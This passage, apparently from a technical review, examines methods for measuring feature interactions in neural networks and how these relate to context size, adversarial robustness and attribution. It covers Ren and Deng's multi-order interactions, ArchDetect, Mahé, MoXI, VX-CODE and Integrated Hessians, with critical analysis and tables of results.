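Ren and colleagues average I^(m) over pairs and images before they compare the two kinds of image. That step removes more information than it seems to. Let V(m) be the mean output when m randomly chosen patches are visible. If i, j and S are all random, then S∪{i,j} is simply a random set of m + 2 patches, and S∪{i} and S∪{j} are random sets of m + 1. So

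average of I^(m)(i,j) over all pairs = V(m + 2) − 2V(m + 1) + V(m)

The right-hand side measures how sharply the curve V bends as more of the image becomes visible, and it contains no pairs. A negative value near the end means that the last patches add less and less to the correct category's score, or reduce it. We would expect this if the attack works only when nearly all of the altered image is visible, so that hiding a few patches undoes part of it. One could check this by masking random patches and plotting the score, without measuring any interactions.

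The published values seem too large to be averages over all pairs. If the fall at 0.95n and the shares in the table come from the same measurement, the weighted changes add up to a fall of more than 100 in log probability, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that lowered the raw score by 8. The values may be this large because the 200 sampled pairs were mostly neighbouring patches, which tend to interact more strongly.

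Ren and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why large contexts are more sensitive. They prove that, if v(S) is the uncertainty about the category given the visible patches, I^(m) equals the information that i and j share about the category once the m context patches are known. They then argue that a larger context includes more altered patches, so the attack affects it more. This second step is plausible but not proved, and it does not predict how large the difference should be. They describe the result as partially proved.

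### Removing the large contexts

If attacks work through large contexts, removing those contexts should weaken the attacks. An image with k visible patches has no contexts larger than k − 2, so masking part of the image removes all larger contexts from the decomposition. Masking also reduces the weight of the smaller contexts. When 30% of the patches are hidden, the terms for m = 0 keep about 70% of their weight and those for m = 0.5n keep about 40%.

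Ren and colleagues generated adversarial images, stopping each attack as soon as it succeeded, and then dropped 10%, 20% or 30% of the pixels at random. For comparison, they applied *cutout*, normally a training method, to the finished adversarial images, blanking out one square covering 25% of each image. The table shows how many of these images the networks then classified correctly.

| Network | Cutout (25%) | 10% dropped | 20% dropped | 30% dropped |
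|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 7.1% | 19.6% | 35.6% | 44.1% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 10.6% | 28.5% | 45.5% | 52.3% |
| DenseNet-161, standard | 11.3% | 27.2% | 46.2% | 56.4% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 23.9% | 22.5% | 33.8% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 24.3% | 23.2% | 35.2% | 41.5% |
| DenseNet-161, adversarially trained | 35.7% | 24.7% | 39.3% | 45.7% |

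Cutout did better than 10% dropout in all three adversarially trained networks, by 11 percentage points in DenseNet-161. Dropout at 20% did better than cutout in every network, although it still hid less of the image.

This fits the idea that the attacks need nearly complete images. It is weaker evidence about context size itself, because the two methods should differ little in which sizes they remove. Cutout hides more of the image than 20% dropout, so it removes more of the large contexts, yet it corrected fewer images. This may be because Ren and colleagues replaced each dropped pixel with the average of its neighbours, which smooths the image and could directly remove a fine-grained attack.

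They apply the same reasoning to a published detector of adversarial images, which masks one feature at a time and records the change in the output. Because all the other features stay in place, this measures each feature's contribution at the largest context size, the only size that includes the interactions in the largest contexts. If attacks disturb those interactions most, this is the right context size for detecting them.

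### Do effects agree across contexts of the same size?

To explain why adversarial training helps, Ren and colleagues average the ratio described earlier, a warning sign for cancelling effects, over images and pairs. They call this average disentanglement, or D^(m). It is higher after adversarial training, and they argue that adversarially trained networks therefore learn small-context interactions that belong to one category. By their account, an attacker who wants the network to classify a photograph of a peacock as a bicycle must build the bicycle's large-scale features out of parts that strongly indicate a peacock, which is difficult. None of their experiments tests whether large-context interactions are built out of small-context ones in this way.

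A plot of D^(m) against context size starts and ends at 1 for every network, provided that the pair effects at those sizes are not zero, because there is only one context of size 0 and one of size n − 2. An estimate from 100 contexts would be about 0.1 rather than 0 even if the effects were pure noise, because the average of 100 independent values with random signs is still about a tenth of their typical size.

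### The weak middle

Deng and colleagues compared the strength of interactions across all context sizes. They took the absolute value of I^(m)(i,j), averaged it over pairs and images, and divided the result by its mean over all sizes. This ratio, J^(m), is above 1 at sizes where interactions are stronger than average.

Their image classifiers were AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets, trained on ImageNet and the smaller datasets Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For each network, they used 50 correctly classified images, 200 pairs of patches per image, and 100 contexts of each size per pair. The patches in a pair were at most two patches apart, because nearby patches usually interact more strongly. They also trained simple networks on two tables, one of census records with 12 features and one of television news with 10.

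J^(m) was usually high when the context contained less than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the features and low when it contained about half, so the curve is roughly U-shaped. Interactions in large contexts were stronger for tabular data than for images. Deng and colleagues call the U-shaped pattern a representation bottleneck and conclude that networks fail to learn interactions of medium complexity.

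*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to five vision transformers, five networks for three-dimensional shapes and four language models, including BERT, on three text datasets. The U shape appeared in all of them. It was present by the tenth round of training and stayed stable afterwards.

The pattern is thus widespread, though both papers come from largely the same group. There is much less evidence for the further claim that it distinguishes networks from people. Deng and colleagues argue that a person learns little from a few scattered patches of a horse image, a lot from half the patches, and nothing new from the last few. That sounds right, but they illustrate it with a picture and do not measure it in people.

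### A theory with an adjustable number

Deng and colleagues explain the curve by how networks learn. Training changes the weights in proportion to the gradient of the output, that is, the direction in weight space in which the output changes fastest. Since the output is a sum of terms for each pair and context size, so is the gradient. The term for a pair at size m is the average of one gradient for each context of that size, and the number of such contexts is

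u(m) = (n − 2)! / [m! (n − 2 − m)!]

Now assume that these gradients average to zero, that they have the same variance at every context size, and that they are independent between contexts. The standard deviation of an average of u(m) independent values shrinks in proportion to 1/√u(m). With the weight from the decomposition, the typical size of the update is proportional to

F^(m) = [(n − 1 − m) / (n(n − 1))] · 1/√u(m)

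There are very many medium-sized contexts, so their gradients cancel and the update is small. There are few very small or very large contexts, so their gradients cancel little.

With the real number of patches, the prediction is absurd. For n = 256, F^(m) at m = 127 is about 10³⁸ times smaller than at m = 0, whereas the measured curves have only a moderate dip. Deng and colleagues therefore replace n by a smaller effective number of features, on the grounds that a network's internal features are highly redundant, and report that the resulting curves match the measured ones well. The theorem gives no value for this number, and the shape of the curve depends on it:

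| Effective n | F at the smallest size | F at the middle size | F at the largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

With an effective n of 6, the curve of F relative to its value at m = 0 falls and then levels off. With 10, it drops from 1 to 0.07 at m = 4, reaches a minimum of 0.06 at m = 5 and recovers only to 0.11 at m = 8. With 20, it has a deep trough. A curve that can take all these shapes will fit many sets of data, so the match is weaker support for the theory than it looks. The value at the right end of the curve is always 1/(n − 1) of the value at the left end, so the theory predicts much weaker interactions in the largest contexts than in the smallest, although both papers describe the two as strong.

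The three assumptions have mixed support. Deng and colleagues tested the zero-mean assumption in a ResNet-18, along the five main directions of the gradient, and found means close to zero. Equal variance holds less well. After 40 rounds of training, the standard deviation along the first direction was 0.40 for contexts of 5% of the image, 0.87 for 50% and 1.55 for 95%. They consider this variation negligible compared with the differences in 1/√u(m). That is true for a large n, but less so for an effective n of about 10. Independence is the least plausible assumption, because two contexts that differ in one patch out of 127 produce almost the same masked image and therefore almost the same gradient.

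In their 2025 paper, Deng and colleagues give the cause as *contextual variability*, their name for u(m). They write that medium contexts have the largest gradient variance and are therefore hard to learn. But the theorem assumes equal variance at every size, and the measured spread was largest at 95%. In the theorem, medium sizes are weak only because the average runs over more contexts.

### Would averaging alone produce the dip?

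I^(m) is itself an average over u(m) contexts, so the same argument applies to the measurement, even without any learning. Suppose the "network" is a table of independent random numbers, one for each possible masking of ten features. Each pair effect combines four of these numbers, so effects are equally strong at every context size. But there are 70 contexts of size 4 and only one each of size 0 and size 8. Relative to its value at m = 0, the typical size of I^(m) therefore follows a symmetric U, falling to 1/√70 (about 0.12) at m = 4 and returning to 1 at m = 8.

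Structured functions can do the same. In the majority vote with idle features, the absolute value of I^(m)(i,j) falls from 1 in small contexts to 0 in medium ones and returns to 1 in large ones, although the pair interacts at full strength in every context. Someone who measured J^(m) would conclude that this function fails to represent interactions of medium complexity.

In both examples the middle is low because effects of opposite sign cancel. For one pair in one image, the two quantities from the two groups of experiments fit together exactly:

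|I^(m)(i,j)| = [ratio of agreement across contexts] × [mean of |Δv(i,j,S)| at size m]

Ren and colleagues average the first factor to get D^(m), and Deng and colleagues average the left-hand side to get J^(m). The other factor, the mean of |Δv(i,j,S)|, would settle the question. If it dips when about half of the input is visible, pairs of inputs really do interact weakly in those contexts. If it stays level, the interactions are as strong there as elsewhere and only their direction varies with the context. Measuring it would require no extra sampling, since the same sampled pair effects yield both averages. Computing J^(m) for a network with random weights would also show how much of the curve is due to training.

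Cancellation between independent effects can't fully explain the results for images. With 100 sampled contexts per size, independent effects would shrink to about a tenth at nearly every size that Deng and colleagues measured, and the curve would be flat except at the very ends. The measured curves change more gradually. A likely reason is that contexts of the same size resemble each other more when that size is near either end of the range. Two random contexts of 13 patches differ in about 25 patches on average, and two of 243 in about 21, but two of 127 differ in 127. Effects in similar contexts should mostly agree, so less would cancel towards the ends.

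Cancellation seems to me the more likely explanation, and the gradient measurements also hint at it. The gradients for individual contexts had a larger spread at half the image than at 5%, so individual medium-sized contexts do not appear to be weak. This evidence is indirect, since it concerns gradients rather than the effects themselves, and it comes from only one network.

If it is correct, context matters most in the weak middle, because the other features there determine whether a pair raises or lowers the output. That would also be a problem for the original context map. Without Shapley weights, nearly all of the contexts on that map are medium-sized, where the average is least informative about any single effect.

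### Training networks to use one range of sizes

Deng and colleagues also changed the curve deliberately. Their method compares the outputs for two nested sets of visible patches, S₁ inside S₂, which contain fractions r₁ and r₂ of the image:

Δu(r₁, r₂) = mean of [ v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) · v(S₁) ]

The factor r₂/r₁ cancels what single patches contribute on their own, since S₂ has r₂/r₁ times as many patches as S₁. Apart from a constant, this leaves a weighted sum of interactions. The weights rise up to a context size of about r₁n, then fall to zero near r₂n.

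One extra loss trains the network to classify images from Δu alone, which encourages the interactions that Δu contains. Another pushes the classification from Δu towards equal probabilities for all categories, which discourages them. The formula for Δu includes all context sizes up to r₂n, but in the experiments the losses mainly affected the range between r₁n and r₂n. Training took about three times as long as usual.

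The researchers then compared a normal network with three others: a small-context network with a penalty on contexts above 0.7n, a medium-context network with an incentive to use contexts between 0.3n and 0.7n, and a large-context network with a penalty on contexts below 0.5n. On images, the effect on accuracy was small but not negligible. For AlexNet on Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy was 56.0% for the normal network, 58.7% for the small-context network, 53.9% for the medium-context network and 56.1% for the large-context network. On the other five combinations of network and dataset, the four versions were within about 2.5 points of each other. Networks can evidently classify well with strong interactions in medium contexts, so the dip does not come from a limit on what they can represent.

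Robustness changed much more. This table shows accuracy under attack for the simple networks on tabular data. The small- and large-context versions of these networks combined an incentive for one end of the range with a penalty on the other.

| Network | Normal | Small contexts | Medium contexts | Large contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, census | 38.2% | 42.4% | 15.9% | 7.3% |
| 8 layers, census | 39.3% | 44.7% | 18.1% | 2.0% |
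| 5 layers, television news | 27.0% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 22.0% |
| 8 layers, television news | 25.9% | 28.9% | 22.6% | 20.6% |

This experiment is better evidence for a link between context size and robustness than the comparison of normal and adversarial images, because the researchers changed the context size and observed the result. Small contexts improved robustness modestly, and most of the difference arose because the other two settings reduced it.

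Deng and colleagues also tested whether the networks rely on the layout of objects. They hid either random patches or only patches around the edge, which leaves the centre of the image intact. Large-context networks lost far more accuracy from random masking than from edge masking, which suggests that they rely on the arrangement of parts. For small-context networks, the type of masking made little difference on CIFAR-10, and random masking reduced accuracy less than edge masking on Tiny-ImageNet. Unlike the maps, this experiment varies which patches are visible together, so it is more direct evidence that large-context interactions are global.

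Deng and colleagues also compared how well the networks fit their training data and how well they generalise. For AlexNet on Tiny-ImageNet, the training loss was 0.188 in the small-context network, 0.016 in the normal one and 0.027 in the large-context one. The gap between test and training loss was 1.66, 2.76 and 2.88, respectively. They conclude that small contexts favour generalisation and large contexts favour fitting. The claim about small contexts holds in all four of their image comparisons, if we measure generalisation by this gap, but the claim about large contexts does not, because the large-context networks never fitted the training images better than the normal networks did.

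It is also hard to attribute these effects to context size alone. The penalty on contexts above 0.7n compares the complete image with versions with 30% of the patches hidden, and it is lowest when the category scores for the two are proportional, up to a constant. A network trained this way has to give consistent answers when part of its input is missing. This could make it more robust and prevent overfitting, regardless of any change in its interactions. A fair control would be to train a network on the same masked images with the ordinary classification loss, then compare its robustness and J^(m) curve with those of the small-context network.

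## Can a few chosen contexts stand for all of them?

A sampled average needs a hundred or more contexts for each pair, and it mixes contexts in which the pair may behave differently. Several methods therefore use only a few contexts. Some measure a pair in one or two contexts fixed in advance, and others build up a single series of contexts step by step. Using so few makes it practical to test every pair in an input, but the result depends on which contexts the method uses.

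### Everything else present, or everything else masked

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (2020), introduced Archipelago, which consists of a detector of interactions (ArchDetect) and a method for scoring them (ArchAttribute). ArchDetect measures each pair in the two most extreme contexts. Let R be the set of all features other than i and j. The strength of the pair is

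A(i,j) = ½ · [ Δv(i,j,R)² + Δv(i,j,∅)² ]

so it averages the squared pair effect with the rest of the input as it is and with the rest at baseline. (The full formula also divides each pair effect by the distances between the real and baseline values of i and j, which the researchers set to 1 for text and images.)

The real context reveals groups of features that act together. If a network recognises a cat by its ear, nose and fur, the ear and nose interact when the fur is visible. The masked context is a standard reference point, and the scoring step also uses it.

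Squaring stops opposite effects from cancelling. In the majority vote, where the Shapley interaction index is 0 for every pair, A(i,j) is 1. But squaring also gives a pair whose effect reverses the same score as a pair whose effect is +1 in both contexts.

Anyone interested in context should therefore keep both signed effects, which requires no extra computation. If they differ, at least one other feature changes how i and j interact, but the difference doesn't show which. If they are equal, the dividends of the larger groups containing the pair may all be zero or cancel out.

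Tsang and colleagues present A(i,j) as an estimate of the average squared effect over all contexts, with a coin toss deciding whether each feature is present. But the two contexts it uses are an unusual sample. In an image with 30 segments, coin tosses would produce one or the other about once in 134 million tries. Deng and colleagues did find that average interactions are strongest in very small and very large contexts, so the extremes are a sensible place to look for strong pairs.

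For n features, ArchDetect needs only n² + n + 2 runs of the network, because pairs share most of their masked outputs. An image with 30 segments has 435 pairs and takes 932 runs, whereas sampling 100 contexts for each pair would take 174,000.

### From pairs to groups

ArchDetect next joins pairs that share a feature, so (i,j) and (j,k) become the group {i,j,k}. A larger interaction can exist only if all its pairs interact, so if ArchDetect has found those pairs, this step puts all the interaction's features in one group. But it can also create groups that don't interact as a whole. In x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), feature 2 appears in both terms, so all four features end up in one group, although no interaction involves all four.

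To keep the groups small, Tsang and colleagues merged only the three strongest pairs in each sentence and the five strongest in each image. ArchAttribute then gives each group I the score

φ(I) = v(I) − v(∅)

which is the joint effect of the group when everything else is masked.

The pair effect would be a confusing score for this purpose. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", any two of the negative words together lower the rating by less than the sum of their separate effects. Their pair effect is therefore positive, and a display that coloured words by pair effect would show "bad" and "awful" together as praise. ArchAttribute gives the pair a negative score.

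This score leaves out the context. In "not very bad", the group {very, bad} gets the same score as it would without "not", unless the merging step has added "not" to the group. Tsang and colleagues see this independence as an advantage, because the score carries over from one input to another. They also prove that the scores of all groups add up to v(N) − v(∅), provided that the groups cover every interaction. With only three or five pairs merged, the groups may not cover every interaction, so the scores in the published pictures may not add up to this total.

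### How well does ArchDetect find interactions?

Tsang and colleagues tested the detector on four functions with known interactions, each taking 40 features. Each feature is 1 in the real input and −1 in the baseline, and each function includes a plain sum of features.

- F1 contains products of pairs.
- F2 contains two overlapping ANDs of 20 features each.
- F3 is like F2, but one of the ANDs requires its features to be at baseline.
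- F4 contains one AND of 20 features and a small one that requires features 1 and 2 to be present and feature 3 to be absent.

The table shows the probability that a method ranks a truly interacting pair above a non-interacting one, so 0.5 is chance. Tsang, Cheng and Liu published Neural Interaction Detection in 2017, and the Shapley Taylor index is a variant that takes its contexts from random orderings of the features.

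| Function | ArchDetect | Shapley Taylor index | Shapley interaction index | Neural Interaction Detection | Two-way analysis of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| F2 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| F3 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| F4 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The researchers acknowledge that they chose these functions to suit ArchDetect's two contexts. Two features in an AND of 20 interact only when the other 18 are all present. ArchDetect always includes that context, whereas deciding by coin toss whether each of the 18 is present produces it once in 262,144 tries on average.

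The Shapley interaction index's poor score of 0.50 must come from estimating the index with too few suitable contexts, because the exact index would rank the pairs perfectly. Each AND in F2 switches between −1 and 1, so its dividend is 2. The exact index is therefore 2/19 for a pair inside one AND, 4/19 for a pair inside both, and 0 for all other pairs.

Real networks have no known correct ranking of pairs, so the researchers checked how much the ranking depends on the contexts. They used BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify film reviews, and the image classifier ResNet152. For each input, they listed the 5 or 10 strongest pairs, added another context to the average, and measured how much the list changed. Adding the masked context to the real one changed the list a lot, and far more than adding a second random context to a first. Adding a random context as the third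 changed it much less.

Tsang and colleagues take this stability as support for ignoring all other contexts, but the support is weak. The third context makes up only a third of the average, and a single random context would rarely reveal an interaction that needs a particular mixture of features. The large change at the second step is more informative, because it means that the strongest pairs in the complete input are often not the strongest on their own.

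An appendix compares ArchDetect's visualisations for ten sentences and ten images when it uses both the real and baseline contexts and when it uses only the real context. The researchers conclude that including the baseline context directs the interactions towards more salient words and image regions, but they don't measure salience. The choice of contexts clearly matters, since removing the baseline context changed the number of groups shown in nine of the ten images. For a photograph of a Great Dane, the number rose from one to four.

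### An interaction that both contexts miss

ArchDetect assumes that groups of more than three features do not interact through a mixture of real and baseline values. The argument is that in text, where the baseline is a blank, the blank has no meaning, so combining words with blanks should not create a special effect.

However, a mixture can matter even if blanks mean nothing. Suppose a network has learnt "take it easy" as a phrase that "don't" cancels. Let i, j, k and l be "take", "it", "easy" and "don't". The network outputs 1 if i, j and k are present and l is absent, and 0 otherwise. So i and j interact only when k is present and l is absent.

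| Context S | Effect of (i,j) | Does ArchDetect use it? |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | yes |
| {k} | 1 | no |
| {l} | 0 | no |
| {k,l} | 0 | yes |

ArchDetect gives the pair {i,j} a strength of 0, although the average squared effect is 1/4. The dividends are 1 for {i,j,k} and −1 for {i,j,k,l}, so neither contributes in the empty context and they cancel in the full one. A contrast map would show the influence of both k and l, with C(k) = 1/2 and C(l) = −1/2.

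The merging step partly makes up for this. In the full context, "don't" has a pair effect of −1 with each of the other three words, so ArchDetect finds those three pairs and joins them into the correct group of four. But ArchAttribute then scores the group with all four words present, which gives 0. The display would show the group as neutral, without showing that three of its words form a positive phrase.

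In larger groups, merging may not help at all. If the output requires three features to be present and three others to be absent, all 15 pairs of these features have a strength of 0, so ArchDetect misses the whole group.

### Does a pair act the same way in every sentence?

In *Can I trust you more?*, Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) studied context by comparing different inputs. Their method, Mahé, separates *context-dependent* interactions, which it describes only near one input, from *context-free* ones, which push the output in the same direction wherever they occur. For example, a yellow disc may be the sun or the moon depending on the sky around it, but "not" and "bad" together nearly always make a review more positive.

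For the context-dependent part, Mahé creates variants of the input, such as by switching off randomly chosen words, and records the network's output for each. Variants closer to the original get more weight. Mahé then trains a small neural network on these outputs, uses Neural Interaction Detection to find groups of interacting features from that network's weights, and fits a model with one term for each feature and one for each group.

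Adding interaction terms made the model more accurate on variants it was not fitted to. For a review classifier, the mean squared error was 0.101 with single words, 0.056 with one interaction and 0.024 with all interactions. For ResNet152, the corresponding errors were 0.25, 0.22 and 0.16. For 65% of the 40 sentences in a survey, most evaluators preferred the explanation with an interaction.

Mahé can show that a third word changes a pair's effect, because its groups can be any size. But it only covers contexts close to the original input, and it gives each group one score at that input, so the display doesn't show how the effect varies among those contexts.

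Mahé uses two tests to find out whether an interaction is context-free. The first checks whether the interaction has the same sign in every input where Mahé detects it. The second reverses the interaction's sign in one input by training the network further on variants of that input with altered outputs. Mahé then checks whether the sign also reverses in the other inputs. If it does, the signs are unlikely to have matched by coincidence.

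Several word pairs in the review classifier passed both tests. The classifier had also learnt to treat "too … bad" and "only … worse" as positive, and reversing them largely corrected this. The changes lowered test accuracy by 1.5% on average.

The researchers repeated the tests on an English–French translator, using pairs such as "this" and "event" that lead to the French word "cet". For eight pairs with 19 to 38 examples each, the interaction favoured "cet" in every example. After the reversal, it counted against "cet" in 93% to 100% of examples. In the three cases shown in detail, the translator's overall quality score fell by about 3% to 4%. One of the new translations was badly wrong, turning "This incident made it into the music video" into French for "That's not bad at all!"

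The term "context-free" overstates what these tests show, because they only check the interaction's sign and only count inputs in which the interaction exists. In the three-way AND, the effect of i and j is never negative, so the pair would pass the test of consistent signs even though k controls the interaction completely. Mahé does show how a pair behaves across real sentences, which masking experiments on a single input can't do, but it doesn't show which words in those sentences strengthen or weaken the interaction.

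### Replacing the neighbouring words

Masking leaves gaps in a sentence that a language model may never have seen in training. *Sampling occlusion*, which Jin, Wei and colleagues introduced in 2020, fills the surrounding positions with other plausible words instead. To score a phrase, it takes a fixed number of words on each side, uses a language model to replace them, and measures how much the output changes when it masks the phrase. It repeats this with many replacements and averages the changes:

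score(phrase) = mean over replacements of [ output with the phrase − output with the phrase masked ]

The same researchers adapted *contextual decomposition*, a method Murdoch, Liu and Yu developed in 2018. It splits each value inside the network into a part β that comes from the phrase and a part γ that comes from all other words, and carries both parts forward to the output. Additions are easy to split, but a nonlinear function f is not, because f(β + γ) usually differs from f(β) + f(γ). The adapted version assigns to the phrase the average of f(β + γ) − f(γ) over values of γ from sentences in which the language model has replaced the words near the phrase.

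Both methods average out the influence of nearby words by design. The score of "good" in "not good" reflects the usual effect of "good" among the words that might have appeared near it, and the effect of "not" appears only when the method scores "not good" as a phrase. Comparing the scores of phrases with those of their parts therefore shows how neighbouring words combine. Words further away keep their real values, so they can still affect a score, but the display doesn't show which ones do.

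The methods can also score only unbroken phrases, so they cannot score "not" and "bad" in "not all that bad" without the words in between. Tsang and colleagues compared the scores with people's ratings of phrases in film reviews, using the top and bottom 10% of scores. The correlation was 0.79 for sampling occlusion, 0.74 for the adapted contextual decomposition and 0.84 for ArchAttribute.

### Building up an image patch by patch

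For images, *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) introduces MoXI, which searches for a small set of patches that is enough for a correct classification. It starts from a fully masked image and reveals the patch that alone gives the correct category the highest score. It then adds the patch that gives the highest score together with those already revealed, and repeats this step until the network classifies the image correctly. A deletion version starts from the complete image and removes patches until the classification fails.

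Sumiyasu and colleagues justify this search with *self-context* versions of the Shapley value and the interaction, in which the only players are the ones under study:

φ⁽⁰⁾(b) = v({b}) − v(∅)

I⁽⁰⁾(S,b) = v(S∪{b}) − v(S) − v({b}) + v(∅)

Here S is the set of patches that MoXI has already chosen, treated as one unit. If S is a single patch, I⁽⁰⁾ is the pair effect in the empty context. Adding the two formulas gives

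φ⁽⁰⁾(b) + I⁽⁰⁾(S,b) = v(S∪{b}) − v(S)

so choosing the patch with the highest sum is the same as choosing the patch that raises the output most. MoXI never has to calculate an interaction, and the researchers admit that the algorithm seems trivial in hindsight. The formulas do explain why it avoids redundant patches, though. A patch that repeats what S already contributes has a negative interaction with S, which cancels its individual value.

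They demonstrated this on images of four handwritten digits, where the network had to add up the digits, counting repeated ones only once. MoXI picked useful digits sooner than methods that rank patches individually. Every test image contained its largest digit twice, which is the most favourable case for MoXI.

The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that ViT-T, a small vision transformer, classified correctly. The model divides each image into 196 patches. The table shows its accuracy after revealing the top-ranked 4% of patches, and after hiding the top-ranked 10%. Grad-CAM ranks patches by gradients, and attention rollout ranks them by the network's internal attention weights.

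| Method | Accuracy with 4% visible | Accuracy with 10% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| MoXI | 90% | 16% |
| Shapley value | 25% | not stated |
| Attention rollout | 4% | about 79% |
| Grad-CAM | 2% | about 79% |

MoXI also took only 0.60 seconds per image for insertion and 1.34 for deletion, while computing Shapley values from 200 samples took 17.9 seconds. MoXI typically stopped after 6 insertions or 10 deletions.

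These comparisons favour MoXI, because it optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures. To find the best eight patches, about 4% of an image, it tries around 1,500 masked images and keeps the most successful one at each step. It also produces separate rankings for insertion and deletion, while the other methods have to use one ranking for both. Some of its advantage remains when images are damaged in other ways. When the researchers covered the chosen patches with noise or fog instead of masking them, accuracy again fell faster than with the other methods.

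MoXI follows one chain of contexts, each containing the last, instead of averaging over contexts. This can reveal which surroundings help the network recognise an object. In a photograph of a duck, the insertion version selected patches of the sea as well as the bird, while the other methods highlighted only the bird. But the map doesn't show which of the selected patches interact with each other, or whether the network needs the sea when the whole duck is visible. Sumiyasu and colleagues also note that the search can stop while the correct category is only barely ahead, and that adding more patches may change the classification again.

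### Object detectors and larger steps

A search that adds one patch at a time has trouble with pure interactions. In the three-way AND, no single feature or pair raises the output, so the first two choices are guesses. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) addresses this with VX-CODE, which can add or remove r patches together. With r = 3, it would find the three-way AND in one step.

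VX-CODE explains object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name its category. The output v(S) measures how closely the detections in a masked image match the original detection. For each detection in the masked image, VX-CODE multiplies the overlap between its box and the original box by the similarity of their category probabilities. The highest product is v(S).

Larger steps require more computation, because the number of combinations grows roughly as the number of patches to the power r. Yamauchi and colleagues therefore combine only the 30 individually most promising patches, and only until they have selected 10% of the image. For r = 2, this reduced the time per detection from 768 to 96 seconds with almost no change in the results. However, the 30 candidates may exclude a patch that matters only in combination.

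They tested the method on two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN, using the photograph collections MS-COCO and PASCAL VOC. The insertion score is the average of v as the patches appear in order of importance, so higher is better. The deletion score is the average of v as the patches disappear, so lower is better. SSGrad-CAM++, a gradient-based method, was the strongest competitor overall.

| Detector and dataset | Measure | SSGrad-CAM++ | VX-CODE, r = 1 | VX-CODE, r = 3 |
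|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, MS-COCO | insertion | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
| | deletion | 0.114 | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Faster R-CNN, MS-COCO | insertion | 0.900 | 0.912 | 0.922 |
| | deletion | 0.126 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| DETR, PASCAL VOC | insertion | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.838 |
| | deletion | 0.166 | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | insertion | 0.890 | 0.827 | 0.850 |
| | deletion | 0.140 | 0.067 | 0.063 |

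The method and the test overlap even more closely here than for MoXI. Yamauchi and colleagues describe VX-CODE as a search for the ordering that maximises the sum of v over all steps, and that sum is the insertion score apart from a constant factor. SSGrad-CAM++ does not optimise this score, yet it found better orderings than VX-CODE in one comparison only, for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC. VX-CODE's step-by-step search must therefore have ended up well short of the best ordering in that case. Larger steps reduced the gap but did not close it.

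The theory behind larger steps also has a flaw. Yamauchi and colleagues define the interaction of a group as its joint effect minus the joint effects of all its smaller subsets. For two features, this is the usual pair effect. But for three features that each add 1 independently, the definition gives 3 − (1 + 1 + 1) − (2 + 2 + 2) = −6, although the features don't interact. The Harsanyi dividend avoids this by alternating the signs. The algorithm is unaffected, since it only compares values of v, but its choices for r > 1 can't be read as measurements of interaction.

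A more independent test used a detector that the researchers had deliberately biased. In 70% of its training images, they placed a small square just outside the upper right corner of each object's box. VX-CODE highlighted both the object and the square, while two of the other methods highlighted only the square and a third marked almost the entire box. The researchers added the square themselves, so we know it was a useful clue. We don't know how much the detector also relied on the object, so VX-CODE's picture is plausible but unproven.

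As with the duck, the results for a surfboard depended on the direction of the search. VX-CODE selected the board and the sea around it when adding patches, but only the board when removing them. This suggests that the sea helps the detector when little of the board is visible and matters less when the whole board is visible, which would be a negative interaction between the sea and the rest of the board. Four runs of the detector would be enough to test this directly. A few patches of the board would stay visible throughout, and v would be measured with the sea and the rest of the board each present or masked.

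## What do second derivatives show about a pair and its context?

Masking either keeps a feature or removes it. Derivatives describe what happens when a feature changes only slightly. The *cross derivative* of a function f with respect to features i and j, written ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j, is the pair effect of a very small change. Raise x_i by a and x_j by b, leave all other features at their current values, and compute

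[ f(both raised) − f(only x_i raised) − f(only x_j raised) + f(neither raised) ] / (a·b)

As a and b shrink towards zero, this ratio approaches the cross derivative. The *Hessian* is the table of all such second derivatives, with one row and one column for each feature.

The function f = x₁·x₂·x₃ is the three-way AND when every feature is 0 or 1. Its cross derivative with respect to x₁ and x₂ is x₃, which equals 1 at the input (1,1,1) and 0 at the baseline (0,0,0). As with masking, the interaction depends on the context, but each cross derivative measures it in only one context, which at the real input is the complete one.

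For a smooth function, the masked pair effect is the integral of the cross derivative over all values of x_i and x_j between the baseline and the real input. In the product, the cross derivative is x₃ throughout that square, so the two measures agree. In a trained network they can differ greatly. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) gives the example of a network that has learnt XOR, whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on. The network's output is flat around each of the four possible inputs, so the cross derivative is zero at all of them, although the features interact strongly.

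### Averaging along a path

Integrated Hessians, the method that Janizek and colleagues propose, avoids this problem by averaging cross derivatives between the baseline and the input. It builds on *Integrated Gradients*, an attribution method from 2017. Let x be the input and x′ the baseline. Integrated Gradients fades the whole input in gradually and adds up the effect of each feature along the way:

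φ_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

This score is itself a function of the input, so one can apply Integrated Gradients to it again and ask how much feature j contributes to the score of feature i. For two different features, the result is

Γ_ij(x) = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ

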